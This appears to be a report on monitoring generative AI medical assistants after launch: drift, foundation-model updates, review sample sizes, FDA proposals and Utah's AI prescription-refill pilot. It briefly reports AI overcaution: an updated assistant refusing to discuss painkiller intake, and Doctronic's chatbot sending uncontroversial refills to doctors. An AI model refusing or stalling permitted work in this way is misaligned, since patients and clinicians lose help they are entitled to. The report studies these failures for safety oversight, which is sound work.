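The hospital has least control over the foundation model, which its supplier may replace with a cheaper or faster one. Hall Render notes that foundation models may influence refusals, content policies and output format. After an update, a follow-up assistant might refuse to discuss how many painkillers a patient has taken. Or it might write "Urgency: high" instead of "URGENT", so the software that searches for "URGENT" would not alert the nurse.

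Changes made by the maker or the hospital can also make the assistant less safe. If someone adds "be concise" to the instructions, the assistant may leave out the sentence about when to call an ambulance. If someone adds a new guideline to the retrieval collection but forgets to delete the old one, the search could return either. Further fine-tuning produces new weights, and Cao and colleagues found that even a different random seed can change how often a model complies with harmful requests.

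An assistant's advice can get worse when its patients change, even if nobody edits the assistant. Suppose a clinic tests an intake assistant on adults with booked appointments and later puts a link to it on its home page. Parents start describing their babies' fevers, which the tests didn't cover. Engineers call this kind of gradual decline drift, and a hospital that retests only after updates would miss it. US quality rules require a maker to verify a device again when its design changes, but Lenz notes that a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct modification.

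Innolitics advises makers to negotiate advance notice of changes to the foundation model, as well as version pinning, in which the supplier keeps providing one fixed version. Pinning mostly delays the switch to a new version, because suppliers eventually retire old models. When notice of an update arrives, the hospital can run its tests on both versions, then give the new one to a small share of patients while clinicians read all of those patients' conversations. It should keep the old version available until everyone has moved over safely.

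### Monitoring methods and what they miss

The cheapest method is to repeat the tests from before launch, on a schedule and after every known change. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether running them every night would be enough to detect unannounced model changes by a cloud supplier. The hospital first needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. When Xiao and colleagues tested chatbots twice, the chatbots answered some questions inconsistently, so a few different answers don't prove that someone has updated the model. Fixed tests are good at detecting software changes but can't detect new kinds of patients. If every test case is an adult, the score will stay high even if the assistant gives bad advice about babies.

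Clinicians can also review a sample of real conversations. Software draws the sample at random each week, a clinician marks each conversation safe or unsafe against written criteria, and a second clinician independently marks some of the same ones. The sample has to be random so that reviewers can estimate how common unsafe advice is, which they can't do from complaints alone. This method misses anything the patient left out. If a man having a heart attack mentions only indigestion, the conversation may seem sensible to the reviewer.

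Automatic flagging covers every conversation. A simple rule might flag any chat in which a patient mentions chest pain and the assistant doesn't recommend urgent care, but rules catch only the problems their writers anticipated. A language model can look for less predictable problems, though one built on the same foundation model as the assistant may miss the same warning signs. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring.

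The hospital can check what happened to patients by linking conversations to later diagnoses. It lists everyone the assistant said could wait, searches their records from the 30 days after the conversation, and picks out those who came to the emergency department, were admitted or died. A clinician then reads those conversations and judges whether the assistant should have identified the danger or asked another question. This can expose a mistake that looked harmless in the transcript, but the hospital's records usually show only patients who came back to that hospital.

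Incident reports from patients, relatives and staff can reveal problems nobody thought to look for, such as an alert that sounds in an empty room. However, patients can't report errors they don't know about, such as a blood clot that the assistant misdiagnosed as a pulled muscle. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety, since it may rise because the hospital made the "report a problem" button easier to see.

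#### The reassured patient who never returns

False reassurance is especially hard to monitor because it discourages the visit that would reveal the mistake. Suppose the assistant tells a woman that the tightness in her chest is probably anxiety, and the hospital never hears from her again. She may have recovered, gone to another hospital, or died at home. All three look the same in the hospital's records, and a poorly designed dashboard would count each as a problem solved without an appointment.

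The hospital has to look for patients who come to harm after a consultation that used the assistant. A nurse can phone a random sample of all patients seen with the assistant a week later, and the hospital can check death records and, where the law allows, insurance claims. If the nurse reaches 300 people and none has come to harm, the rate of harm is probably below 1%. If she reaches only 240 of the 300, the other 60 may include people in intensive care elsewhere. The hospital should trace them rather than replace them with people who answer the phone.

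### Why 50 reviews a month is too slow

Suppose clinicians know that 1% of conversations contained unsafe advice at launch and want to notice if this rises to 2%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With $p_0$ as the old rate and $p_1$ as the new one, they need about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 \approx 800$$

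randomly chosen conversations. They would expect 8 unsafe ones at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and could set the alarm at 13.

At 50 reviews a month, this takes 16 months. In that time, a clinic with 20,000 chats a year would have about 270 more unsafe conversations than at the old rate. At 200 reviews a week, it takes four weeks, with about 15 extra unsafe conversations. If each review takes three minutes, this schedule takes ten hours of clinicians' time a week. Larger changes need fewer reviews to detect, roughly 100 for a jump from 1% to 5%.

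Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. A clinic that runs a separate test each month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. It needs a stricter threshold for each check or a chart designed for continuous monitoring.

Flags can reduce the number of chats the clinic has to read. Suppose they mark 1,000 of the 20,000 chats a year, including 120 of the 200 unsafe ones, so 12% of flagged chats are unsafe. If unsafe advice doubles and the flags catch the same share of it, 21% of flagged chats will be unsafe, and reading about 90 of them would be enough to notice the change. But if an update introduces a mistake that the flags miss, the share will stay at 12%. The clinic therefore still needs the random sample, though flagged chats can give it an earlier warning.

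### Accepting more uncertainty before launch

Because nobody can test every possible conversation in advance, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring.

Innolitics strongly supports the change, though it sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers and would benefit from it. It argues that a study before launch measures one model version in one population, months before patients get the product, and that the cost of the study can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring can also find failures that nobody predicted. The point about versions is somewhat persuasive, since even the 100-chat AMIE study in Boston changed models halfway through.

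But monitoring detects harm only after a patient has suffered it, and sometimes misses it altogether. A company with a product on sale also has less reason to look hard for problems. Lenz adds that the FDA's device centre has suggested a similar trade-off in guidance on benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Some of the monitoring ideas may also require new legal powers. The FDA could therefore end up accepting weaker evidence before launch without being able to insist on the monitoring meant to compensate for it.

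The number of patients who get unsafe advice before clinicians notice a problem depends on how many use the assistant in the meantime. Suppose 2% of its conversations are unsafe, the maker claimed 1%, and clinicians read 50 a week. They will need about 16 weeks to notice the higher rate, whether the clinic limits use or opens the assistant to everyone. With open access and about 385 conversations a week, roughly 120 patients will get unsafe advice over those weeks. If the clinic allows only 50 conversations a week and clinicians read them all, about 16 patients will, and a clinician can phone most of them the same day.

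The trade-off is reasonable for a small launch of an assistant whose mistakes are visible and easy to correct, but much harder to justify for an assistant that tells people at home whether their chest pain needs urgent care.

### Confidential files on foundation models

A company building on someone else's model may not know enough about it to answer the FDA's questions. The discussion paper suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, in which the model's developer would give information to the FDA in confidence. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file without seeing the developer's trade secrets. In MedTech Dive, the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compares this with drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA how it makes the capsule without telling the drug company.

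According to Innolitics, the FDA would want the file to cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different patient groups, and commitments to give notice of updates. The update notices would help most with monitoring. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

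The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A hospital also couldn't read a confidential file, so it would still need its own tests and its own contract terms on updates.

### What the comments asked for

According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, and their advice conflicted. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

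Business groups mostly wanted clear rules proportionate to risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's risk grid as a guide to evidence and monitoring, but warns that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to design around the categories. It calls for tests of specific tasks, because a general finding of "competency" could imply humanlike ability. It also objects to treating patient-facing functions as riskier by default, since a tool that prepares someone for a future appointment is very different from one that changes their medication today. This distinction is fair as long as the patient waits for the appointment before acting.

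*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups argued that technology companies should answer for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that would protect patients and still support innovation.

A doctor can't inspect a foundation model, as the providers say, and a maker can compare results across many hospitals. But the hospital has the records that show whether a patient who was reassured later came back with a heart attack. The maker needs the hospital's help to track these outcomes, so a sensible contract would assign each task to whoever has the information for it. The FDA has asked how to divide the work, and Arnold & Porter list clinicians, institutions, professional societies and standards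 bodies as possible participants alongside manufacturers.

Patients' views on monitoring are clearer from an earlier FDA consultation, which closed in December 2025 and covered all AI devices. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after launch, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and address the lack of resources, particularly at rural and safety-net hospitals. A small rural hospital may well be unable to spare ten hours a week for reading transcripts.

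After the 2026 paper came out, Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. The proposed monitoring would not help someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about chest pain. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring and said vendors should keep their products working well, though in her experience "that's not always happening".

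### Utah's prescription refills

Utah's programme is an example of reducing supervision in stages. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes Utah as the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. The state waived some of its laws for the company Doctronic under a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme for trying out new technology.

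*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes how Doctronic's chatbot handles prescription renewals. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the patient to a doctor from Doctronic's telehealth service. In the first phase, doctors review every refill order. In July 2026, the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

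Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah in March to halt the programme. The board's head, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news. Speaking for himself, he objected that the list of 190 drugs included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months, so an old prescription may no longer be appropriate. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thought Utah should have demanded data on refills before launch.

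Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, replied that Doctronic had been too cautious so far, often sending uncontroversial decisions to doctors. The programme has also removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, said opposition to medical AI came mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Such fears, even if real, don't change clinical risks such as a patient on a blood thinner developing an ulcer.

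Boyd's reply is more relevant, and needless referrals are fairly safe errors. But they don't show how often the chatbot approves a refill it should have refused. If Doctronic makes the chatbot less cautious to save doctors' time, the doctors' earlier reviews will also be weaker evidence about the new version.

The published evidence doesn't fill the gap. Utah has released some initial data, and Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in 2026. In July, Doctronic's only publication was a paper by company scientists, which reported that its diagnoses matched doctors' in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations. That paper tested the diagnosis of new complaints, which is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become dangerous.

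A good overall record could also hide a problem with one drug. If doctors reviewed 3,000 refills and found no dangerous ones, the rate of dangerous refills would probably be below 1 in 1,000. But if those refills were spread evenly over 190 drugs, doctors would have reviewed only about 16 per drug. It would make sense to end full review one group of drugs at a time, starting with those that need little monitoring, and to keep checking a random sample afterwards. Doctors could continue to review every blood thinner refill.

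Follow-up is also difficult because a patient who bleeds may go to a hospital whose staff don't know that a chatbot renewed the prescription. The programme therefore needs hospital or insurance records to count such cases. The state's oversight board has five AI specialists and no doctors, so it is poorly qualified to judge these cases.

### When to pause, go back or seek new approval

In its 2025 consultation, the FDA asked what should trigger a closer evaluation of an AI device, as RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports. A hospital needs its own answer before launch, and could start with these:

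| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The assistant tells a patient with a listed emergency to wait | Pauses that function the same day and contacts patients who got similar advice |
| An emergency alert reaches nobody | Pauses the assistant until a test alert gets through |
| Random reviews find 13 unsafe conversations in 800 | Requires a clinician to approve every message while staff look for the cause |
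| The supplier changes the model without notice | Pauses the assistant and repeats all the tests |
| A new version fails a test that the old one passes | Returns to the old version |
| Reviews fall a month behind | Reduces the number of chats until clinicians catch up |
| Someone proposes a new language, patient group or function, or less supervision | Makes a new decision, with new tests |

Going back to an old version helps only if the new version caused the problem. If parents have started asking about their children through an assistant meant for adult patients, the old version will have the same problem, and the hospital has to block those conversations or send them to a nurse. The hospital should also practise switching back, because the old model may no longer work with the current records system.

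Some changes need a regulator's approval too. In the United States, the maker of a device with 510(k) clearance generally needs a new clearance for a major change in intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan like UpDoc's can cover some changes in advance. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering a range of controls for changes to generative devices, from records in the maker's own quality system to FDA authorisation before the change.

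Before restarting a paused assistant, the hospital should add the failure to its hazard log and its test set, along with several new cases of the same kind. For example, if the assistant missed a heart attack that a patient described as indigestion, it should also have to recognise one described as a sore jaw.
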